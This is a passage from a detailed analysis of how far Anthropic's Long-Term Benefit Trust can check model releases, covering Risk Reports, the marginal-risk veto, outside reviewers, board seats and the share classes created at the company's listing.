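The results went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the RSO, who had to decide whether the company had shown that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. For a high-stakes decision, they would probably ask for criticism from inside and outside the company first. If they were not convinced, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, which meant bringing in ASL-3 protections and testing again to confirm that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4. A trustee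 might have thought that the model did need ASL-4, but the executives only had to share the report with the trustees after deciding to deploy, so she might not have seen the evidence until the ASL-3 work was finished.

If the new protections had not been ready in time, the executives could have approved temporary ones that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or passing dangerous subjects to a weaker model. They would have shared that plan with the board and the trust. The executives could have used the temporary protections even if a trustee had called them inadequate.

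The last step before release was the Safeguards Report. Staff had to show, among other things, that they had several layers of defence, that people paid to attack the system could not consistently get dangerous help from it, and that the company would quickly find and fix any weakness. The chief executive and the RSO decided whether the report was good enough and then sent it to the trustees. This was the trustees' best opportunity, because they had all the evidence and the model was not yet on sale. A trustee who objected might have persuaded the executives to wait, or persuaded the directors, who had received the same papers and had authority over the chief executive. If she persuaded neither, the release went ahead. Replacing directors would almost certainly have taken longer than the notice period.

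After the launch, Anthropic had to re-approve the protections at least once a year. By then a doubtful trustee could have pointed to months of real use, but the rules gave the trustees no vote on re-approval either.

### What Risk Reports changed

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks, whereas a Capability Report dealt with whether one model had come close to a threshold. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what protections are in place, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given other companies' models.

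The Risk Report is more useful to a trustee because it deals with whether the company should be doing what it does, rather than whether a model has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic has started using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain in the next one how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The trustees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security and other safety work, and Anthropic must disclose in each Risk Report the goals it missed.

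Version 3.0 dropped the phrase "before moving forward", so the trustees may now learn of a decision later than they would have under the earlier wording. The chief executive and the RSO now share their decision and the report with the trustees "promptly" after approving it, and nothing requires them to delay a release until they have done so. In practice, they may still tell the trustees first.

Risk Reports come out every three to six months instead of with each new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it doesn't have to send the analysis to the trustees in advance or ask for their views. Since version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can set a report's cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If a model were released the day after the cutoff and the next report came out six months after the one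 it missed, the public would wait almost seven months for a Risk Report that covered the model.

The regular briefings partly fill this gap. Anthropic has to tell the trustees about its plans and developments in model training, tests, protections and risk analysis, which ought to include the next big release. How well this works depends on how often the briefings happen, which the policy specifies only as "regularly". Monthly briefings would warn the trustees of nearly every launch, but if briefings were half-yearly, they would learn about some models from the news.

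Two smaller changes affect the quality of what the trustees read. First, under version 2.2 they received any outside experts' comments along with the report. Under version 3.0 and its successors, those comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, but the list of what the trustees receive includes only the internal feedback. Second, in version 3.0 Anthropic gave the job of producing that feedback to "separate internal reviewers", while the current version requires only that the company ask for comprehensive internal feedback. The trustees could ask for whatever is missing, but they may not know that an outside expert has raised an objection.

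### The power to refuse a Risk Report

The trustees' only veto over a decision to go ahead concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. Suppose several competitors already sell models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Anthropic might conclude that its own new model is dangerous too, but that withholding it would hardly make the world safer, since the terrorist could use a competitor's. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

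The rule lets the trustees refuse on a question where they could previously only advise. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had warned that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections. It attached the footnote to the rule on policy changes, under which the board decides after consulting the trust. The argument from marginal risk is the one most open to abuse, because every company in a race can use the others' conduct to justify its own. It therefore makes sense to let five people with no stake in Anthropic's sales reject it.

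Under the policy, Anthropic needs the trustees' approval when marginal risk plays a major role in its argument for a decision. When the argument rests only partly on marginal risk, Anthropic must disclose more, for instance about how its competitors compare and what it has done to promote regulation, but doesn't need their approval. Some accounts make this veto sound broader than it is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes approval as necessary whenever the decision is "partly based" on marginal risk.

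The policy doesn't say who decides whether a role is major. The RSO makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so in practice an executive who wants to release the model may also decide whether the trustees get a vote. That executive could try to avoid the vote by arguing that the model was safe enough in absolute terms. Doing so would carry some risk, because at least 200 employees read the full report and an outside reviewer might dispute the claim. Still, the rule works well only if the RSO is honest, and it protects the trustees least when an executive is determined to avoid their vote.

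It is also unclear how the veto applies between Risk Reports, because the trustees approve reports rather than releases. If Anthropic wanted to release a model when no report was due, and its case depended heavily on marginal risk, the rule could require it to write a report and win approval first, or it could mean that there is nothing to approve yet. The RSO would again decide which reading to follow. Under the second, the trustees could use their veto only after the model had been released. Anthropic could remove the doubt by making the release itself depend on the trustees' approval.

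### Outside reviewers

The trustees can also make Anthropic submit all or part of a Risk Report to outside experts. This power was narrower under versions 3.0 and 3.1, which required Anthropic to arrange a review if a report covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and the public version left out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust could each decide that a report had left out too much, so the trustees did not need anyone else's agreement on that point. Since version 3.2 they have been able to ask for a review of any Risk Report, whatever the model can do.

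The reviewers must know testing for dangerous abilities well, including the ways such tests can mislead. Neither their organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people must also have no close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm that depends entirely on the goodwill of Anthropic and similar companies. The trustees cannot nominate reviewers, but they can keep rejecting Anthropic's choices until it proposes one they trust.

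This is the policy's best answer to the complaint that the trustees lack expertise. They don't need to understand elicitation techniques if they can have an expert read the report and tell them whether the tests were any good. The reviewers see almost everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including criticism of how the company treated them.

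The reviewers examine the report, and Anthropic expects to spend some time on their follow-up questions, but it does not promise them access to the models. If the company's tests missed a danger, the reviewers may notice that the testing was inadequate but be unable to find the danger themselves. Since version 3.4, Anthropic can also give different sections to different reviewers, so perhaps no one outside the company will have read the whole report.

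Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trustees, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days, so even a review that starts at once may finish more than five weeks after the trustees receive the report. A review that the trustees request after reading the report will finish later still. The executives have usually made their decision before a review ends, and no rule suspends that decision during the review. Anthropic has said that it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. That would help the trustees most when they have to vote on a marginal-risk case, because they would have an independent opinion before voting.

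### Changes to the policy

Anthropic has not set out how long the trustees have to respond when the board consults them about a change to the policy, or how the board must treat their advice. Its changelogs record what changed and often why, but not what the trustees thought, so an outsider can't tell whether the trustees improved a draft, opposed it or raised no objection.

Anthropic published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and, if it followed its own rule, consulted the trustees on each one. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that, among other changes, dropped the promise to pause without adequate protections. Other changes look technical but affect when the policy's other rules apply. For example, Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if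 AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays level.

The reason it gave is fair enough, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But a model becomes "highly capable" by crossing that threshold, and this is one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review. A small change of definition can therefore postpone a safeguard, and the trustees had only a right to be consulted about the change. They lost little in this case, because they can now request a review anyway. The board could redefine marginal risk in the same way.

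### Reports that someone broke the rules

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Under version 2.2, such reports went to the RSO, who had to tell the board promptly about breaches that posed a material risk. A complaint about the RSO's own conduct could go to one or more directors. Under version 3.0, staff can choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not work under the RSO, and the board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators could not confirm. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure that also lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

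The trustees have no part in any of this. Staff cannot choose to report to them, and the company need not tell them about a breach, even one that endangered the public. This gap is odd because the defence of the trust as a backstop assumes that the trustees can see whether the company is keeping its commitments. The most direct evidence that it isn't would be a complaint from an employee, which would go to the executives and the board.

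The trustees may still hear of such reports from the directors they elected, who receive the quarterly updates and could pass on anything serious. The Trust Agreement also gives the trustees information rights, which might cover them. Anthropic publishes some of its failings too. In October 2024, besides the weak elicitation, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. It said that all of these posed minimal risk. Publication is probably enough notice for lapses this small. But if the executives preferred to keep a serious breach quiet, the trustees would depend on a director or employee willing to tell them.

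Employees can also compare what the company writes with what they see at work. Version 3.0 gave the final, unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. In version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed this to at least 200 employees and gave the rest a lightly redacted version, because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. It would still be hard to mislead 200 readers, but fewer people from outside the teams that did the work now see the full reports, and they are the readers most likely to notice what those teams missed.

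### How the written policy compares with others

Other companies give outsiders even less information. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they published the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that companies and critics could check the score.

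Anthropic came first with 34 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent. Anthropic therefore leads a weak field, and could raise its score by 20 percentage points by copying its competitors where they do better.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy 75 percent for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. The median company scored zero on this criterion, and no other company scored above 25 percent. The study discusses the score under the heading of independent oversight, but it measures the position of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is an Anthropic executive. The RSO and the chief executive make the decisions that the trustees are supposed to check, so the score is no evidence that outsiders can restrain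 either of them.

The grades are also based only on written commitments, which the researchers warn may not match actual practice. A policy that sends every report to the trustees earns the same credit whether or not they read the reports, while a company with a strict but unwritten habit of consulting outsiders would earn none. The method's clear advantage is that anyone can repeat it from public texts, whereas only people inside Anthropic know what happens when a report reaches the trust.

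Two of the study's general criticisms also apply to the trustees' position. The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Anthropic is clearer about ordinary releases, which the chief executive and the RSO decide, but its rule on marginal risk leaves it unclear when the trustees' veto applies. The researchers also warned that companies which measure their risks against their competitors' could all lower their standards together. Anthropic has since come to rely more on such comparisons, and the same policy rewrite gave the trustees a veto over the resulting arguments. The study appeared in 2025, before that rewrite, so its scores don't account for the veto or the trustees' powers over outside review.

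## What the trustees can do through the board

A trustee who finds a Risk Report unconvincing usually has no vote on it, so she can force a delay only through the board of directors. The trustees first have to agree on what they want and persuade the directors or replace some of them. A majority of the board then has to order the delay, and the executives have to obey.

### From a report to an order

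The trustees vote under the Trust Agreement, which was still private in early October 2026. A Voting Agreement was also private, and loops points out that it might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs became a trustee that month. He filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, bringing the number of trustees to four. If a simple majority is enough, a decision needs three votes and fails on a tie.

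The trust may be able to remove a director in a day. It holds the only share of Class T stock, and for most of its seats nobody else has to agree to a removal. Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it.

Finding a replacement takes longer. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, gave up his trust seat on 22 May 2026, and it was still empty on 7 October, 138 days later. That is the only public measure of the trust's speed, and it may not show how fast the trustees would act in an emergency, since they had no obvious reason to hurry and Anthropic was preparing its listing. They could save weeks by keeping a list of vetted candidates who are willing to serve.

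The board then votes, and under Delaware's ordinary rule a majority of the directors at a properly called meeting decides. With all seven present, the trustees need four votes. Directors can meet by phone, within hours or days depending on how much notice the bylaws require. Under the charter in force just before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

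If the chief executive ignored the order, the board could dismiss him, which would also take four votes. The trustees could not dismiss him themselves, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told the same outlet she could imagine a dismissal like Sam Altman's happening at Anthropic.

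Since Anthropic doesn't have to hold a release while the trustees read a report, persuasion is the only option they can count on having time for. They might have time to remove a director if they already agreed to do so, but they almost certainly wouldn't have time to search for a new one. The trustees get more warning of some other events. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust in advance if it plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or if a majority of its shares is about to change hands. Trustees could use that time to press their directors to block the deal.

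A board order issued after a model's launch could still prevent some harm, because Anthropic can cut off access to a model that customers use over the internet, though it can't undo harm people have already done with it.

### How the trust's seats grew

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, gaining seats as the company reached time and funding milestones. The spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust elected one of five directors at the end of that year and would eventually elect three.

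The charter set a firmer timetable, under which the trust would reach its full share of seats on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, if that came earlier. By TheWrap's count, Anthropic had raised $7 billion by December 2023. If the board had accepted that figure at once, the trust could have elected a majority from about August 2024. The actual date is uncertain because some of the money may have been pledged rather than paid, and because the board may have made its determination later. Directors who wanted to keep the trust in a minority could have done so by delaying the determination, but only until May 2027.

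| Date | Change on the board | Directors credited to the trust |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 of 6, if the trust appointed him |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7, the majority Anthropic announced |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 of 6 |

The reasons given for these choices had little to do with judging dangerous models. When Hastings joined, Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of the trust, praised his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, so he would know how a large technology company's board works and how much its executives can leave out of a presentation.

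### Whether the majority was real

Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust elected a majority of the board, partly because nobody outside Anthropic could be sure who the trust's fourth director was. When Anthropic announced Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, it said the trust had appointed them, but it didn't say so for Liddell. Kingston first assumed the fourth was Liddell, but Zach Stein-Perlman persuaded him that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president.

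If Anthropic was counting its president, the trustees had put only three outsiders on a board of seven, and the announced majority depended on an executive the board is supposed to supervise.

The evidence favours Liddell over Daniela Amodei as the trust's choice. Working from the charter, loops found two seats for common stockholders, held by the Amodeis, and one for investors, held by Yasmin Razavi. That left Liddell in one of the trust's four seats. The order of events also fits. The board apparently had five members when Hastings arrived in May 2025. If Daniela Amodei had already counted as the trust's choice, the trust would have had three of the five seats, and Anthropic could have announced a majority then, eleven months before it did.

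The draft prospectus also supports this. The Straits Times reported that in the listed company the ordinary stockholders and the founders elect both Amodeis and one director whom Anthropic had not yet named. Liddell was already on the board, so he presumably holds one of the trust's seats. None of this is conclusive, because Anthropic could have moved directors between seats. Anthropic could settle the question by disclosing who elected each director.

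Kingston's other reason was that Kreps left the board 38 days after the announcement. That left three directors credited to the trust and three elected by stockholders. From then until at least October, the trust's directors could not outvote the others even if they voted together, and Dario Amodei could break any tie in which he had no conflict of interest.

The trust still had its right to a majority. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by electing someone to the empty seat, and loops urged them to do so soon. Until they did, no one could vote from that seat, so anyone who counted it when assessing the trust in the summer of 2026 would have overstated the trust's strength. Kingston also found it odd that Anthropic's own description of the trust still put the majority in the future.

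### The fourth seat after the listing

Accounts of the listed company differ on how many directors the trust elects. The Straits Times, Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026) and most other coverage give four out of seven. In some accounts, the trust directly elects only three. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, agrees that the Class T directors form a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier".

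According to HeadTopics, a board committee must consent before one Class T director can take or lose the seat, which would explain all three versions. When Anthropic listed, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said this condition lets a committee that the founders control help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. His comments appeared in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

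The trust therefore has four seats, but it controls only three of them alone. Anthropic accordingly wrote on the cover of its October prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. The November revision kept the same broad arrangement. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust's single share still gives it the power to elect and remove most of the board.

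The trustees control three of the board's seven directors, so they need a fourth vote to be sure of a majority. That vote has to come from the director in the shared seat or from one of the directors elected by the founders' votes.

A shared seat also gives the founders an advantage when it is empty. Suppose the trustees propose a candidate and the committee refuses her. If the trust must elect whoever takes the seat, the founders can't fill it with their own choice. But the board would have six members, three from each side, and if the listed company kept the old rule on ties, the chief executive would decide them. A long stalemate over the seat would therefore suit him better than it would suit the trustees.

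Once most of the co-founders have gone and the staggered three-year terms that KSL described begin, the founders would no longer be an obstacle to the trustees, but directors could become harder to remove. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders of a company with a staggered board can remove a director only for cause, which means serious misconduct or neglect rather than disagreement. If Anthropic's charter makes no exception for Class T directors, trustees who disliked a director's judgement on safety might have to wait for that director's term to end.

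### What a Class T director owes

The trustees choose a director but can't tell her how to vote. Once elected, she has the same balancing duty as every other director. If she voted to delay a model only because the trustees told her to, she would be failing in that duty. The trustees can tell her why they are worried, and they can replace her after the vote.

Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations gives wide latitude to directors who form their own view. A court must accept how a director balanced the competing interests if she was well informed, had no disqualifying personal interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. An investor who lost money because Anthropic held back a model could not win merely by showing that the directors put safety ahead of profit.

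But the same test applies to directors who approve a dangerous release. If they read the reports, asked sensible questions and concluded that the benefits justified the risk, they are as safe from liability as colleagues who voted to wait.

Directors' own shareholdings make little difference here. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express's account of the prospectus, and a delay might cost him a great deal of money. But under the Delaware statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest when a director strikes this balance, so anyone who wanted to exclude him from a vote on a release would need another reason.

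Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. The minimum is 2 percent of the outstanding shares at a private company. At a listed company, it is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported before the sale, 2 percent of Anthropic would have been worth about $30 billion. Now a pension fund with $2 million of stock can sue, whether it thinks the directors were too cautious or too reckless. A charity that feared an AI catastrophe could buy enough shares to bring a case, though it would still have to pass the generous test above. The trust can remove directors who neglect the mission, but it probably could not sue them, because it holds one share with no economic rights.

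Ordinary investors have little power over Class T directors, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the trust's interests may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. To keep her seat, a Class T director has to satisfy the trustees. The director in the shared seat needs the support of only the trustees or the committee, because removing her takes both.

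### The safety and risk committee

The board's committee on safety and risk is the obvious place for a worried trustee to start. Its members at the time of the prospectus, Narasimhan and Liddell, both seem to owe their seats to the trust. Anthropic introduced Narasimhan as someone who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the most regulated industries. That experience is useful on this committee because a drug company has to hold back a profitable product until outsiders decide the evidence for it is good enough. But he also has to run Novartis, and neither he nor Liddell is a specialist in AI safety.

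Two directors can question executives and alert the rest of the board, but they have only two of its seven votes. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for the board to decide whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. The safety policy leaves that decision to the executives. The board can overrule them, but it doesn't have to vote on a release.

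OpenAI's arrangement is stronger, at least in its written terms. Its chief executive ordinarily decides whether to release a model, as Anthropic's does. But Stokel-Walker describes an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that gave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even of a model that met the company's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business.

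A written power is not much use if its holders don't want to use it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are further from the business. The best arrangement would combine this distance with OpenAI's explicit power to halt a release.

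Anthropic could come close to that without changing the trust. Delaware law generally lets a board delegate its powers to a committee, so four directors could authorise the safety and risk committee to pause a release. Trustees would then need to persuade two people instead of four. A later board majority could take the power back, but only by a vote that the trustees would probably hear about.

### A "controlled company"

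Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to keep executives off the committees that set pay and choose board candidates. It exempts any company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. These "controlled companies" are usually family firms or subsidiaries, whose dominant owner can protect its own investment. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board.

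The exemption fits Anthropic badly. The trust has no money to look after, and its purpose is to keep some distance between the board and management. But its control over the board let Daniela Amodei join the nominating committee. The trustees still choose who fills their own seats, so the harm may be small. It would be larger if this committee also had to approve the shared seat, because the president would then help decide whether one of the people supervising her could stay.

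Even with the exemption, a controlled company needs an audit committee of independent directors to oversee its accounts. Anthropic's lead independent director is Hastings, according to KSL. Companies usually create this role when the chair is not independent, so that someone else can lead the outside directors when they meet without management. A trustee with doubts about a release could call him first.

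### When two of the four disagree

Suppose the trustees receive a Risk Report in 2027 and want Anthropic to hold back its new model for two months. All seven board seats are full. Two of the four Class T directors agree with the trustees, but the other two have read the same report and think the protections are good enough. Both Amodeis and the third director elected by stockholders want to go ahead.

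| What the trustees do | Votes to delay | Votes to release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Remove both opponents and leave their seats empty | 2 | 3 | Release |
| Replace both opponents | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| Replace one opponent, while the committee protects the other | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Replace one opponent and persuade the third stockholder-elected director | 4 | 3 | Delay |

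If both opponents hold seats that the trust controls alone, the trustees can win without anyone else's consent. But if one holds the shared seat, the founders can block the trustees by having the committee refuse consent. The trustees would then need a vote from a director the founders helped elect.

Removing directors is not enough in any of these cases. The trustees also need two new people who are ready to serve and who, after looking at the evidence themselves, agree that the release should wait. The new directors' legal protection depends on being well informed, so if they voted for a costly delay an hour after joining the board, an investor with $2 million of stock would have a better case against them. Even if candidates are already waiting, they might need a week or two to read the report and question the staff who wrote it. With a majority of one, the vote for delay would also fail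 if either new director changed their mind.

The trustees may get more from threatening to remove directors than from removing them. Directors who know they could lose their seats might accept a compromise, such as releasing the model to a small group of customers first. Anthropic has done this before with Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. But the two opponents might sincerely believe the model is safe, and they might be right. If the trustees dismissed directors whenever they disagreed, capable people would be reluctant to serve, and those who did would have less reason to think for themselves. Frazier had this kind of decision in mind when he called the choice of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

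Commercial pressure would make all of this harder. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, it introduced two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026, the day before it began presenting its shares to investors. Trustees who wanted more time for those models would have been asking the board to delay a flagship product just before a very large share sale. If they had needed new directors first, the models would probably have been on sale before the board could vote. The directors would then have been deciding whether to withdraw models that customers were already using, which would hurt the company more than a short delay and take stronger evidence to justify.

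## Who can override, amend or end the trust

Trustees who delayed a flagship model just before a share sale would anger many of the people who can change the trust. Before the listing, these were mainly the stockholders, who needed a very large majority and the support of most of the board. Since the listing, the seven founders can decide any ordinary stockholder vote, and Mowshowitz thinks they need only the employees' help to overrule the trustees.

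### Three ways to change the trust before the listing

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's rights. In one, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. In another, the trustees and the directors could agree on one without asking the stockholders, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. This limit makes sense because trustees who chose most of the directors could otherwise have picked people willing to enlarge the trust's powers, without needing anyone else's consent.

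The remaining option was the stockholders' override, which did not require the trustees' consent. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the figures from the charter, under which stockholders could pass a change in either one combined vote or three separate votes.

| Who had to approve | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Combined vote:** all stock with ordinary voting rights | At least 75% | At least 85% |
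| **Or separate votes:** founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 investment round | Majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| **In either case:** the board | At least 75% | At least 75% |

The increase took effect one year after the trust gained the right to fill its full share of board seats, whether or not the trustees had filled them. Stein-Perlman wrote that the trust gained this right in November 2024, so the higher figures applied from November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were a majority. An account that gives only 75 percent or only 85 percent is therefore right for part of the period.

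Under the 85 percent rule, anyone with more than 15 percent of the votes could defeat the combined vote. But objectors also had to defeat the separate votes, where the founders were in a strong position. If the charter defined the founders as the same seven people as today, and they held roughly equal amounts of stock, any two of them had about 29 percent of the founders' stock. From November 2025, that was enough to defeat the separate votes. Before then, it took four founders. The two could still lose the combined vote if everyone else together held 85 percent of the stock.

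Neither count included non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own share. By late 2025 it was publicly known that Amazon and Google, whose large investments had worried Stein-Perlman in 2024, held no voting shares, so neither could help pass or block an override. They could still pressure people who had votes, since Anthropic relied on both companies for money and computing power.

The trust's best protection was that a change needed the votes of three quarters of the directors. That meant six votes on a board of seven, or five on a board of six, as in the summer of 2026, so any two directors could stop a change in either case. The protection was weaker before Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, because the trust had elected only one director until then, and a single dissenter can't stop a three-quarters vote on a board of four or five.

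Under Delaware law, a board must also propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. No majority of stockholders, however large, could therefore have taken away the trust's stock without the board. This does not fit Anthropic's public description of the override, which gave the board no role. Stein-Perlman found that description odd and misleading if it referred to the charter, but suggested it might refer to the Trust Agreement.

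### The Trust Agreement as another way in

The trust elects directors through its Class T stock, and the Trust Agreement determines who runs the trust and what they must aim for. Anyone able to rewrite the agreement could therefore change who elects the directors, by altering how trustees are selected, or change the purpose of those elections, by telling trustees to give more weight to profit. Neither change would require altering the stock or the charter.

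The shared amendment procedures that Morley and colleagues describe offer some reassurance, but they do not mention the board in their account of the stockholder override. If holders of 85 percent of the voting stock could change the agreement without the directors' approval, the agreement was easier to change than the charter, and the directors the trust had elected would have had no vote on the change.

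In the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic could settle this without publishing the agreement by letting someone he trusted read it under a confidentiality contract and then say publicly whether it raised serious concerns. This would have been little trouble for the company, which could have chosen a reader whom investors also trusted.

The company and its larger long-term stockholders can ask a court to make the trustees follow the trust agreement, but they cannot use the lawsuit to amend it.

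The company is unlikely to sue the trustees, because its board would normally make that decision, and the trust elects most of the directors and can remove them. Investors don't have that reason to hold back. Morley and colleagues describe the test for whether investors can sue as a percentage of equity, which need not mean voting stock. According to Financial Express (2026), Amazon owned close to 11 percent of the company after the listing and Alphabet, Google's parent, owned nearly 10 percent, counting shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. If those terms survived the listing, two companies with no ordinary vote might still be able to take the trustees to court.

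How much this threatens the trustees depends on what duties they have. One commenter asked whether they have a positive duty to see that the company makes a profit. The trust's purpose combines profit with the mission, so an investor could argue that trustees who chose very cautious directors had neglected profit. A court would probably not interfere with a reasonable judgement, but defending a lawsuit takes time and money, and trustees might choose less controversial directors to avoid one.

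In principle, someone who thought the trustees were too timid could use the same right. Anyone bringing that case would need to be a large, patient investor who wanted Anthropic to put less weight on profit, and there are few of those.

### Five kinds of stock

The founders had no special share in the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic added one in a later draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven published drafts. In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company planned to balance the trust's powers by giving new votes to the founders, who together held only a small minority stake after outside investment. A month later, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to CNA's *Anthropic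 seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*.

The listed company has five classes of stock, which Financial Express and NDTV Profit describe in similar terms.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | Yes | One per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
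| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | None | Elects and removes the Class T directors |

According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, Class F's voting weight adjusts at each vote so that it always comes to 50.1 percent. If Anthropic issued a billion new Class A shares, the founders would own a smaller part of the company but keep the same control over general votes. Amazon and Google could not change that by selling their stock either. Class N shares generally become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them, but the founders' votes would adjust for those too.

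Founder LLC's seven members vote on how to use its Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four can usually direct it, though Libnanews reports that some decisions need more. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of at least three other members to use the 50.1 percent. If there is no majority, the Class F share generally votes in proportion to the Class A votes cast, so public investors could decide the matter. The members can't tie if all seven vote, but they could if a departure left six.

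The founders' 50.1 percent covers the election of the three directors who do not hold Class T seats, proposals from stockholders, and other questions that Anthropic puts to stockholders as a whole. It does not cover the election or removal of Class T directors. If a decision needs more than an ordinary majority, Founder LLC can block it but cannot pass it alone. Anthropic told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder, according to UA.News.

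Anthropic probably had to follow the old rules to make some of these changes. If the committee's say over one Class T seat was new, it reduced a right attached to the trust's stock. On Stein-Perlman's reading of the charter, reducing that right required approval from three quarters of the board. Six directors were serving when Anthropic asked for the stockholders' approval, so at least five would have had to agree, including at least two of the three credited to the trust. The trustees might have resisted this change or willingly accepted it in exchange for keeping their other seats.

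### Which votes can end the trust's power now

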